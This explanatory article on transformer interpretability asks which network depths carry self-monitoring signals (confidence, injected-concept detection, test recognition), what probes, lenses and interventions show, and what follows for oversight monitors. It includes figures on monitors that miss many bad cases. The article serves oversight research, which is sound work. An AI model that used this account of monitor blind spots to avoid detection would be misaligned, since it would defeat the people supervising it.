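# Which network depths carry self-monitoring signals and why it matters for oversight

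## What does it mean for a signal to sit at a particular depth?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which process the text through a series of steps called layers, usually several dozen. The network's intermediate results between the first and last layers are long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with access to a model's internals can record these activations and look for information in them. Much of this information is about the text, such as its language, its topic, and the word likely to follow. Some is about the model itself, such as whether its answer is likely to be right, whether someone has tampered with its activations, or whether it is probably facing a test rather than a real user.

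Self-monitoring signals interest people who supervise AI systems because they carry information about the model that its written output may leave out. A growing number of papers report where in the network these signals appear, often as a single layer number. That number can mean several different things, and what an overseer can conclude from it depends on the meaning.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

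A transformer first cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a position. At every position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what is there. Because both parts write by addition, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a running sum. If h₀ is the vector that stands for the bare token and uₖ is whatever layer k adds, then after layer ℓ the stream holds

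h_ℓ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_ℓ

After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction.

A signal has a token position as well as a depth. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to answer trivia questions and then state its confidence. They could raise or lower the stated confidence by altering activations at the line break just after the answer, but the same alteration one token later had no effect.

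Layer numbers are not comparable across models. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and Qwen 2.5 7B has 28, so layer 25 is 40% of the way up the first and 89% of the way up the second. Researchers therefore often quote relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. This assumes that models spread roughly the same sequence of processing across their layers, however many they have. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this assumption, finding in three models that the layer where one self-monitoring signal peaked rose with the number of layers. Because only three models were compared, relative depth is best treated as a rough scale.

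### Signals about the model itself

A self-monitoring signal is an internal state that carries information about the model's own processing, knowledge or situation, rather than about the subject of the text. A monitor is a system outside the model that reads the model's text or activations to flag problems. A monitor may read self-monitoring signals, but it may also read other states, such as one that marks a request as being about explosives.

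Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and the model answers 1887, two years too early. Its activations will encode that the question is about Paris, as any competent model's would, because this is clear from the question alone. A state that encodes "my answer about Paris is probably wrong" is different because its accuracy depends on what this particular model answered. If a second model read the same question and answered 1889, its corresponding state should encode that the answer is probably right.

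A self-monitoring signal is easy to confuse with a property of the text. Questions on obscure subjects tend to get wrong answers, so a classifier that predicts errors from activations may only be detecting obscurity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a confound of this sort in earlier experiments where a model had to predict labels that the experimenters had derived from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the layer-0 vectors of two words from the prompt, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as the model or better. On one three-way task with Llama 3-70B, they scored 50%, against 46% for the model.

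Singh and colleagues also argue that a state is not *about* another state just because the two vary together. Kumaran and colleagues draw a related distinction, borrowed from decision neuroscience. First-order confidence is a readout of the same signal that produced the answer. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, and only this would let a system recognise an error after committing to it. The definition of a self-monitoring signal given above is weaker than either standard, since it requires only that the state carry the information. Researchers can therefore study *where* these signals sit while the dispute over whether models introspect remains open. The field also has no agreed stricter definition. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no consensus on what "metacognition" covers.

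### Decoded, used, reported

"The model represents its own uncertainty at layer 30" could mean that an outside observer can decode the uncertainty from that layer, that later layers use it, or that the model can report it. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

Probes can show that a signal is decodable at a particular layer. A researcher records activations at that layer, labels each case by whether the answer was right or wrong, trains a small classifier on them, usually a linear one, and tests it on new cases. The logit lens does a similar job without training. It applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which words score highest there. A refinement, the Jacobian lens, corrects for changes in how successive layers encode information. Success with either tool shows that a simple method can extract the information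 at that layer, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

To show that a model uses a signal, a researcher has to change the model's activations and see what happens. Steering adds a vector to the activations, such as the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and checks whether behaviour shifts. Ablation removes part of an activation or replaces it with an average; if behaviour suffers, the model was relying on that part. Patching copies an activation from one run into another; if the second run's output moves towards the first's, the copied activation was enough to carry the difference. None of these methods is foolproof. Steering can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, and ablation can show no effect because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. Kumaran and colleagues found such redundancy in Magistral Small,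 a reasoning model, where patching at the line break affected stated confidence but ablating the same spot had little visible effect.

A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer simply because its training data contained that description, so a self-report requires more than a true sentence. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions. The self-report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, this dependence must not run through the model reading its own earlier output, and the model must register the fact about its state internally before putting it into words. Lindsey changes the state and then asks the model about it, which tests causal dependence. These experiments give only indirect evidence on the fourth condition, as Lindsey acknowledges.

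The difference between what a probe can decode and what a network uses is clearest in small models whose task has a known solution. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to convert a number N into base B and return the digit at place D. The textbook method computes N/Bᴰ as an intermediate step. Probes decoded that quotient almost perfectly at the position of the D token (R² of 0.96 at layer 2, where 1 is perfect), as one would expect if the network followed the textbook method. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with readings from other runs. Readings from a run with a different N or B did not change the answers, but readings from a run with a different D switched them to the donor run's answers in 99.84% of cases. The output therefore took only D from that position, even though a probe could decode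 the whole quotient there. The probe evidence is weakened further because some of the intermediate quantities were nearly as decodable in the same networks before any training.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar result for nested brackets. Probes could track how deeply nested each position was, but ablating that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points.

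The mismatch also runs the other way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching a single object's activations could change the count, though probes could only weakly recover the count from those activations. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same kind of position with over 90% accuracy, but patching there had no effect. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have selected one where the network no longer used the information.

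These are toy models, and Sharma and colleagues say nobody has tested whether their result holds at scale. But in Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, Kumaran and colleagues could also decode whether an answer was correct at positions where steering had no effect.

A signal can also be decodable at a given layer without showing up in what the model reports. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a retrieval task on which a final-layer probe recovered the right value in 74% of the trials where the model had output a wrong one. A monitor could still use such a signal because it only needs to decode it, but simply asking the model may not reveal it.

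### Why a peak does not locate a computation

Many studies train one probe per layer and plot accuracy against depth. The model may compute the signal at a different layer from the one where accuracy peaks, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose layer 10 of a 40-layer model checks an answer against stored facts and writes the result along one direction of the residual stream, with +2 meaning "probably wrong" and −2 meaning "probably right". As Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. If layers 11 to 30 leave that direction alone, a probe at layer 30 can read the result as well as a probe at layer 10, even though layer 30 computed nothing about the answer.

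The accuracy curve can even peak at the wrong layer. Suppose the model reaches its verdict at layer 10, but unrelated material along the same direction adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A probe that treats every positive reading as "wrong" will then be right 84% of the time. If a layer between 10 and 30 removes some of that material and the noise falls to 1, the same probe will be right 98% of the time at layer 30. Accuracy then peaks twenty layers after the model reached its verdict. This case is plausible, because Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information in this way.

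One remedy is to probe only what each layer adds, h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ, as *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does. In the example, such a probe would succeed at layer 10 and drop to chance at layer 30. But it would also succeed at a layer that erased the verdict, since erasing it means adding its negative, and at a layer where attention only copied the verdict from another position.

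Real models show the same gap. Kumaran and colleagues found that steering Gemma at the line break after its answer changed its stated confidence most at layers 21 to 25. After controlling for the probabilities of the answer's tokens, activations at that position explained the most variation in confidence near layer 40. A peak in probe accuracy shows where a signal is easy to read, but the computation that produces it may happen in much earlier layers.

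### Four depths that studies report

Most published layer numbers refer to one of four locations: where the experimenter injected a change, where the model computed the signal, where the signal is easiest to read, or where it reaches the output. Research on concept injection shows that these locations can be far apart. In these experiments, the experimenter adds a vector that stands for a concept to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices anything.

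Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concept vectors into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model (33% to 66% depth) during one turn of a conversation, then removed them and asked the model about them in the next turn. The logit lens first showed a tendency towards "yes" around layer 48 (75%). This tendency was clearest at layers 58 to 62 (above 90%) and weakened sharply over the last two or three layers, and by default the model answered "no". A report that gave only one of these figures could place the signal almost anywhere in the upper two-thirds of the network.

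The signal first appears in the lens at layer 48, but the model may compute it elsewhere. Finding where requires interventions, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports for Gemma 3 27B. Injection worked best at layer 37 (60% depth). Among the MLPs after that layer, ablating the one at layer 45 (73%) had the largest effect, reducing the rate at which the model detected injections from 39% to 24%. Detection didn't disappear, so that MLP accounts for only part of it.

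Lindsey's often-quoted figure, about two-thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, is an injection depth. A disturbance added there has the most effect on the model's answers, and the layers that respond to it must be at that depth or later.

A logit lens can mislead in the same way as a probe. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B either to choose in an ethical dilemma or to predict what it would choose after reasoning at length. The lens showed the two runs diverging at layer 60. But transplanting that layer's attention pattern from one run to the other accounted for only 23.9% of the difference in output.

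### Scoring a detector

Studies of probes usually summarise performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones.

A probe might score nine answers for likely error, giving the four wrong answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five right ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.85. To raise alarms, someone must also choose a threshold. At 0.55, the probe catches three of the four wrong answers (a true positive rate of 75%) and flags one of the five right ones (a false positive rate of 20%). At 0.75, it flags no right answers but catches only two wrong ones. The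 AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests language models that answer questions about another model's activations. On one task, an oracle was right only 50% of the time because it said "no" to nearly everything. Its AUROC was still 0.83, which means the signal was present but the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

The opposite case, in which a monitor has a high AUROC but misses many bad cases, matters more for oversight. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.957, where 1 is perfect. With its threshold set to keep false positives within 5%, it caught 64% of the cases it was meant to catch. At those rates, if 100 requests in 10,000 were bad, the monitor would catch 64 of them and raise up to 495 false alarms.

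## How are abstraction, task information and decisions spread across the layers?

Claims about where a model represents facts about itself usually assume that early layers combine tokens into words and names, middle layers interpret the text, and late layers prepare the prediction of the next word. This account holds fairly well as an average over many texts and models, but it is much less reliable for a particular layer or task.

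### From BERT to stages of inference

The account goes back to studies of BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave probes access to one more layer at a time and recorded how much each layer improved the probes' scores on eight labelling tasks. The probes could identify parts of speech at the earliest layers, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran its modules in roughly this order. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly the whole network.

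The order held on average, but single sentences could depart from it. In a baseball report containing the words "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to "organisation", meaning the team, only after they identified Toronto as the thing being smoked. Other BERT research also complicated the idea that meaning is found in the top layers. The review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) points out that in one study said to place semantic features in the higher layers, performance on only one semantic task peaked at the last layer. Performance on three others peaked around the middle and then got considerably worse. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that even part-of-speech information was spread across more layers than its peak suggested.

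For models that continue text, the standard reference is Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, who deleted and swapped layers in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They proposed four stages:

- **Detokenisation.** The first layers join pieces of words and names. Attention here goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens.
- **Feature engineering.** Probes improve quickly at this stage, yet the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
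- **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many components push towards particular next tokens, and the lens starts to converge on the model's eventual output.
- **Residual sharpening.** The last layers suppress unlikely tokens and remove features that the prediction no longer needs.

The three-part account merges the last two stages. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may follow a different sequence.

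In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) showed that the middle layers of a network are often the best place to read what a text is about. They used each layer's output as a summary of the text and tested it on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. The pattern also appeared in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

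### Combining information and passing it on

A layer that holds a good summary need not have produced it. Two studies from 2026 therefore tried to separate components that combine information from components that pass it on. Both used a branch of information theory that splits what two sources, X₁ and X₂, tell us about a target Y:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Suppose Y is a coin flip and the sources X₁ and X₂ are both copies of it. Either source alone determines Y, so the one bit of information is redundant. Now suppose X₁ and X₂ are separate coin flips and Y is whether they match. Neither source alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so the bit is synergistic.

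An extension of this method measures how the present activity of two components predicts their activity one step later. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* applies it to pairs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, and computes two scores for each pair. The composition score measures information that the two heads carry only jointly at both steps. The preservation score measures information that each head carries separately at both steps. Each head's final score is its average composition minus its average preservation across pairings with all the other heads.

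The study computed these scores for Qwen3-8B as it answered ten school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Heads that favoured composition were concentrated in the middle layers, while those that favoured preservation were more common near the input and output. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same arrangement in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, using prompts from six task categories. This arrangement was absent from networks with random weights and emerged gradually as a smaller model, Pythia-1B, was trained, so it comes from learning and not from the transformer design.

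A high composition score is weak evidence of abstraction by itself. At each generated token, both studies reduced a head's output vector to one number, its length, so the scores describe how the strengths of two heads' outputs rise and fall together but leave out what information those outputs carry. The scores also cover only pairs of heads because, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes, a full decomposition over all components is intractable.

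*Unveiling the Reasoning Process* provides a more direct test, using word patterns such as ABBA, which can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". It trained a probe to recognise the patterns in one vocabulary, then tested it on another with no words in common. The probe read only what each layer added to the residual stream. Transfer was best in the middle layers, where a second probe was less accurate at identifying the last visible word. The middle layers were thus adding information about the pattern but less about the particular words. This is good evidence for abstraction, though the patterns were simple and the probes had only 120 sequences in each vocabulary.

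Both studies also tested how disrupting the scored heads affected performance. In Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K accuracy fell most when composition-heavy heads were removed first and least when preservation-heavy heads were removed first, with random removal in between. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced performance on a maths benchmark more than disturbing random or redundant heads did. This is partly expected from the definitions, since a network can lose a redundant component when others carry the same information. The result shows that the middle heads are hard to replace, but the outer heads may still contribute substantially.

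"Middle" is also a loose term here. The composition-heavy region began fairly early in Qwen3-4B, alternated with preservation-heavy layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and was broad and noisy in Gemma 3 12B. In all three models, the region lay away from the outermost layers.

### Recovering answers from written reasoning

Information about how to solve a problem follows a similar but less tidy pattern. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice on each GSM8K question. In one run the model reasoned in writing, and in the other it had to give only the final number. The researchers copied the activation at a single token of the written reasoning into the last prompt position of the direct-answer run, at the same layer, then let the model continue and checked its answer.

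The table shows the share of patches that led to a correct answer, averaged over questions. It includes both runs where the written reasoning succeeded and runs where it failed.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer without a patch | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| Lowest layer | 18.2% (layer 5, 16% depth) | 24.4% (layer 7, 25% depth) |
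| Highest layer | 32.7% (layer 17, 53% depth) | 35.3% (layer 28, 100% depth) |

Both models do better with patches from the middle and late layers than from the early ones. LLaMA peaks halfway through its layers, while Qwen peaks at its last layer. Qwen's result seems hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers only prepare the next word.

Qwen's peak at layer 28 is much less puzzling given how patching works. Layer 28 is the last layer, so no later layer can process a patch made there. The unembedding converts the patched vector into a token, and the model writes the rest of the answer by processing the prompt plus that token as usual. A last-layer patch can therefore affect the answer only through its first token, but that can be enough to correct it. In one LLaMA example, a patch at layer 32, also the last, came from the word "increases" in a failed solution. The new answer opened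 with "increases the value of the house" and reached the correct profit of $70,000. Qwen's peak shows how much a different opening word can help a model told to skip its reasoning, but it is not evidence that the last layer holds the solution.

The two models also seem to do arithmetic at different depths. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from the same two models. Simple calculations often failed when the removed layer was one of Qwen's deeper layers or one of Llama's mid-depth layers. This fits the direction of the difference in the patching results, including Qwen's higher rate in the late layers as a group. However, the connection is an inference from a separate experiment, and Llama's exact peak deserves little weight because its middle and late groups differ by only 1.4 percentage points.

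The finding in the paper's title should also be read with care, because each question allowed a great many attempts. A 150-token solution in LLaMA offers about 2,400 combinations of token and layer. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of questions in LLaMA and 99.7% in Qwen, including nearly all the questions on which written reasoning had failed. The share of patches that worked is more informative. In LLaMA's failed runs it averaged about 13%, and a randomly chosen successful run had a higher share than a randomly chosen failed one 82% of the time. When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still produced the right answer, so disturbance alone explains some of the effect.

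The experiment also leaves unclear how often a patch carries a solution and how often it just restarts the reasoning. Patches that made LLaMA write out full reasoning led to the right answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for patches followed by a bare answer. Patches from verbs worked better than patches from operands and results, and patches from early in the reasoning worked better than later ones. If patches mainly carried a finished answer, we would expect those from later tokens and the results of calculations to work best. The experiment locates states that help a model solve a problem, but it does not show that those states contain the solution.

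### When a decision becomes separable, and when it matches a word

A decision is linearly separable at a layer if a simple classifier can tell from the activations which option the model will need. For the model to express it, the activations must also favour the right output token. The unembedding scores each token w by comparing its own vector u_w with the final state h:

score(w) = u_w · h

A state can separate "cat" from "dog" perfectly along a direction that hardly affects either word's score. A probe can find that direction, but the logit lens measures only the directions that the output step uses.

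*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compared linear classifiers with the logit lens in vision-language models, which feed image features into a language model. On multiple-choice questions about images, a linear classifier roughly matched the full model's accuracy at layer 14 in LLaVA-7B (about 40% depth), layer 16 in InternVL2-8B (about 50%) and layer 20 in OneVision-4B (about 60%). The classifier improved little after these layers, while the logit lens's accuracy rose later. The late layers were turning an answer that was already separable into the letter the model had to write.

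A second experiment shows the conversion more directly. The researchers asked the models to classify images and changed the option letters between questions, so that "dog" might be option A in one and option B in the next. At each layer, they checked whether the most similar activations came from images of the same class. In the middle layers, up to 90% did. In later layers, the figure fell below 40% as the activations regrouped by answer letter. Two pictures of dogs could have similar activations in the middle layers but very different ones later, because the answer was A for one and B for the other.

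Emotions follow the same order in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles several kinds of input. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that probe accuracy levelled off at layer 20, while the matching emotion word typically entered the lens's top 50 candidates at layer 23. Steering worked best at layer 19. The probe scored highest at layer 27, but by then the model's wording was largely fixed and an added vector could no longer redirect it.

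In some cases the information never becomes aligned with the right words. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked Qwen3-8B to count items in short passages. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly at every layer tested, yet the model answered correctly only 7.2% of the time. The directions that encoded the count were nearly at right angles to the output vectors for digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032, so the count added at most about 3% of what it would have added to a digit's score if the two had been aligned.

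For a model to state a signal, the signal must reach the position from which the model answers, and its direction must match the output vectors. Garcia retrained the output vectors for nine digits, which raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among digits, but left it at 0% in free writing. Adjusting the attention weights in earlier layers raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1%. The probes had read the count at the positions of the counted items, but the model answers from the last position of the prompt.

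A late rise in the lens can also be partly an artefact. Layers may encode the same content with different scales and offsets, which *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) calls "representational dialect". The lens decodes every layer as if it were the last, so it can miss content that is present in another form. The gap between probe and lens is therefore better evidence of when information takes the form the output step needs than of when the model reached its decision.

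### How well do the stages hold up?

Image inputs provide a good test of the first stage because image features are not fragments of words, so they should have little need for layers that join fragments together. Palacios and colleagues found this to be the case. Cutting image features out of the first six layers left average performance above 90% of normal, whereas removing a few early layers for text made performance collapse.

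There is less support for the claim that each layer has a fixed role. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on ten datasets after removing layers one at a time. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems and by about 1% on a set of coding problems. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy on the maths set by about 25% and reduced it on the coding set by about 6%. A layer's importance also changed once other layers had been removed.

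Earlier studies found that layer importance varied little across tasks, largely because of how they measured it. They compared the direction of a layer's input with that of its output and treated a small change as a sign that the layer hardly mattered. But later layers can amplify a small change. Layer 16 of OLMo looks unimportant by this measure, yet removing it cut average accuracy by 66%. Across three models, the measure gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, and was off by a substantial margin in 53.6%.

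Networks can also lose individual layers without losing the function of a whole stage. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining, and found that models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. The main exception was the first layer, where deletion was catastrophic. They suspect that residual connections let a model develop many partly independent routes to the same prediction, so losing one route does limited damage.

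The effect of removing layers depends on the task. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and retrained it on answers from the original model. It kept nearly 90% of its performance on classification tasks but only 63.4% on tasks that required writing a solution, summary or program. Removing a single layer could sharply reduce accuracy in maths and coding while leaving summaries largely intact. The effect also depends on which layers are removed. Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by directly measuring the loss of accuracy. They removed 22% of the layers of LLaMA 3 8B and kept accuracy above 75% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Earlier pruning had reduced accuracy on this test much sooner.

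After these tests, the stages still describe where different kinds of processing tend to happen, but they don't specify what each layer does. A layer number found on one task may not apply to another, even in the same model.

### What the account predicts about self-monitoring

If self-monitoring signals follow the same pattern, their depth should depend on what the model needs to compute first. A state that encodes "my answer is probably wrong" requires a candidate answer, so it should appear in the middle layers or later. Recognition that a prompt looks like a test might need only cues in the text, so it could form as early as other judgements about the type of text. The best depth for a probe probably varies between signals, as it does for ordinary properties of text. In Gemma 2 2B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found truthfulness most readable in the middle of the network and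 toxicity and sentiment later, which gives some reason to expect that deception probes will have their own depth profile.

The account also predicts that probes should detect self-monitoring signals some layers before the logit lens does. Some signals, like Garcia's counts, may never reach the output in usable form, so a probe could detect them even though the model couldn't report them. In the last layers, a signal that doesn't affect the next word may become harder to read as the activations reorganise around that word. It is a separate empirical question whether a particular band of middle layers holds the contents that a model can report.

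Removing one layer should usually weaken a self-monitoring signal without eliminating it, and the layer that matters most should vary between models. Some results would count against interpreting a signal as self-monitoring. If the signal is fully readable before the first layer runs, it is probably a property of the text, like the one Singh and colleagues found in the layer-0 vectors. If it appears only in the final layers and tracks the probability of the next token, it may just be a by-product of choosing that token.

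## Is there a band of layers whose contents a model can report?

The main evidence for such a band comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) place it between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so their layer numbers are percentages of depth, about four points apart.

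The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain's specialised processes share a small amount of information through a common store, and a person can report whatever enters it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the theory's predictions about function and take no position on whether models have experiences.

### How the Jacobian lens works

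The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates how a middle layer's contents affect what the model will write. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. For very small changes this relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues computed these matrices on 1,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged them to get one matrix per layer:

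J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and passages

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output steps, a normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the words with the highest probabilities are the readout.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and "spider" is represented by the first at layer 20 but by the second at the last layer. An activation of (1, 0) at layer 20 then contains "spider", but the logit lens scores the word using only the second number, so the score is 0. If raising the first number by 0.1 at layer 20 raises the second by 0.08 at the last layer, the Jacobian converts (1, 0) into a vector whose second number is 0.8, which gives "spider" a positive score.

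The averaging separates a state's general effect on what the model is disposed to say from its effect in one prompt. If the prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely. In a story, it might make "web" more likely. Over many contexts these effects tend to average out, leaving a tendency to say "spider" at some point.

The tuned lens, another existing method, also uses one linear map per layer but trains it to predict the model's final output, so it skips intermediate steps. On a question where the model must identify Mars before answering "red", the J-lens shows "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers, whereas the tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" but produces only fragments of words before layer 58. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens recovered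 that step best of the three.

Between layers 38 and 58 of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens recovers concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. Studies that locate a signal by where it first appears in the logit lens may therefore place it too late in the network. For example, the signal that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues first saw at 75% depth may have been present earlier, in a form that the logit lens could not detect.

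### Where the band begins and ends

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts look like noise. Around layer 38, they become concentrated on a few words, and the top word starts to persist from one token position to the next. At the same depth, the J-lens vectors, which are the directions the lens assigns to different words, spread from a small subspace to fill most of the residual stream.

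Around layer 92, the top word stops persisting across positions and the lens's accuracy at predicting the next token jumps, so the last layers mostly prepare the next word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' signal also weakened sharply over the last two or three layers, which fits this upper boundary.

Gurnee and colleagues call the three regions sensory, workspace and motor. They note that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper. They also acknowledge setting the upper boundary partly after seeing the data, without a principled definition of what separates workspace content from output preparation.

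The band holds a limited amount of readable content at once. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so a large enough combination of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few vectors with positive weights, and call the set of activations these can produce the J-space. To estimate how many vectors are active, they added vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The count was near zero before the band and about 25 inside it. These vectors accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the middle layers hold lies outside the J-space.

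The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens's top 25 anywhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all the animals on the list appeared once it had read the first few, including ones it had not yet reached. When the list changed category, the old words disappeared within a few words. A monitor that reads one token position could therefore miss a concept that was readable a sentence earlier.

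All these measurements depend on the J-lens. If the lens simply failed in early layers, the band would seem to begin where the lens started working. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change at the same depth without using it. They replaced a country's name in a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' input vectors:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

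The input is country B at α = 0, country A at α = 1, and a mixture of the two in between. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved from its pure-B state towards its pure-A state. In early layers this distance was roughly proportional to α, so at α = 0.3 the activation was about 30% of the way to A. From about layer 38 onwards, the activation stayed close to B until α passed a threshold, then switched abruptly to A.

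This supports a real change in processing near the start of the band, but the lower boundary at layer 38 is best read as the end of a gradual transition rather than a sudden step. The range of α over which the activation switched narrowed steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The part of the activation inside the J-space settled on one country somewhat earlier than the rest.

### Does the model use what the lens reads?

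A readout could match the model's answer without contributing to it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

The swap was bound to have some effect on the answer, because the J-lens selects directions by their influence on output. For a better test, the researchers recorded the model's activations as it prepared to talk about a concept, then split the resulting vector into a part that 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5%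 for the remainder. That 5% fell to zero when they held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, so the remainder had apparently worked only by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

The results for silent reasoning depend less on how the lens was built, because the model never says the intermediate concept. In the question about the web-spinning animal, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers then derived vectors for intermediate concepts without the J-lens and split each one, as before, into a J-space part and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-lens coordinates fixed.

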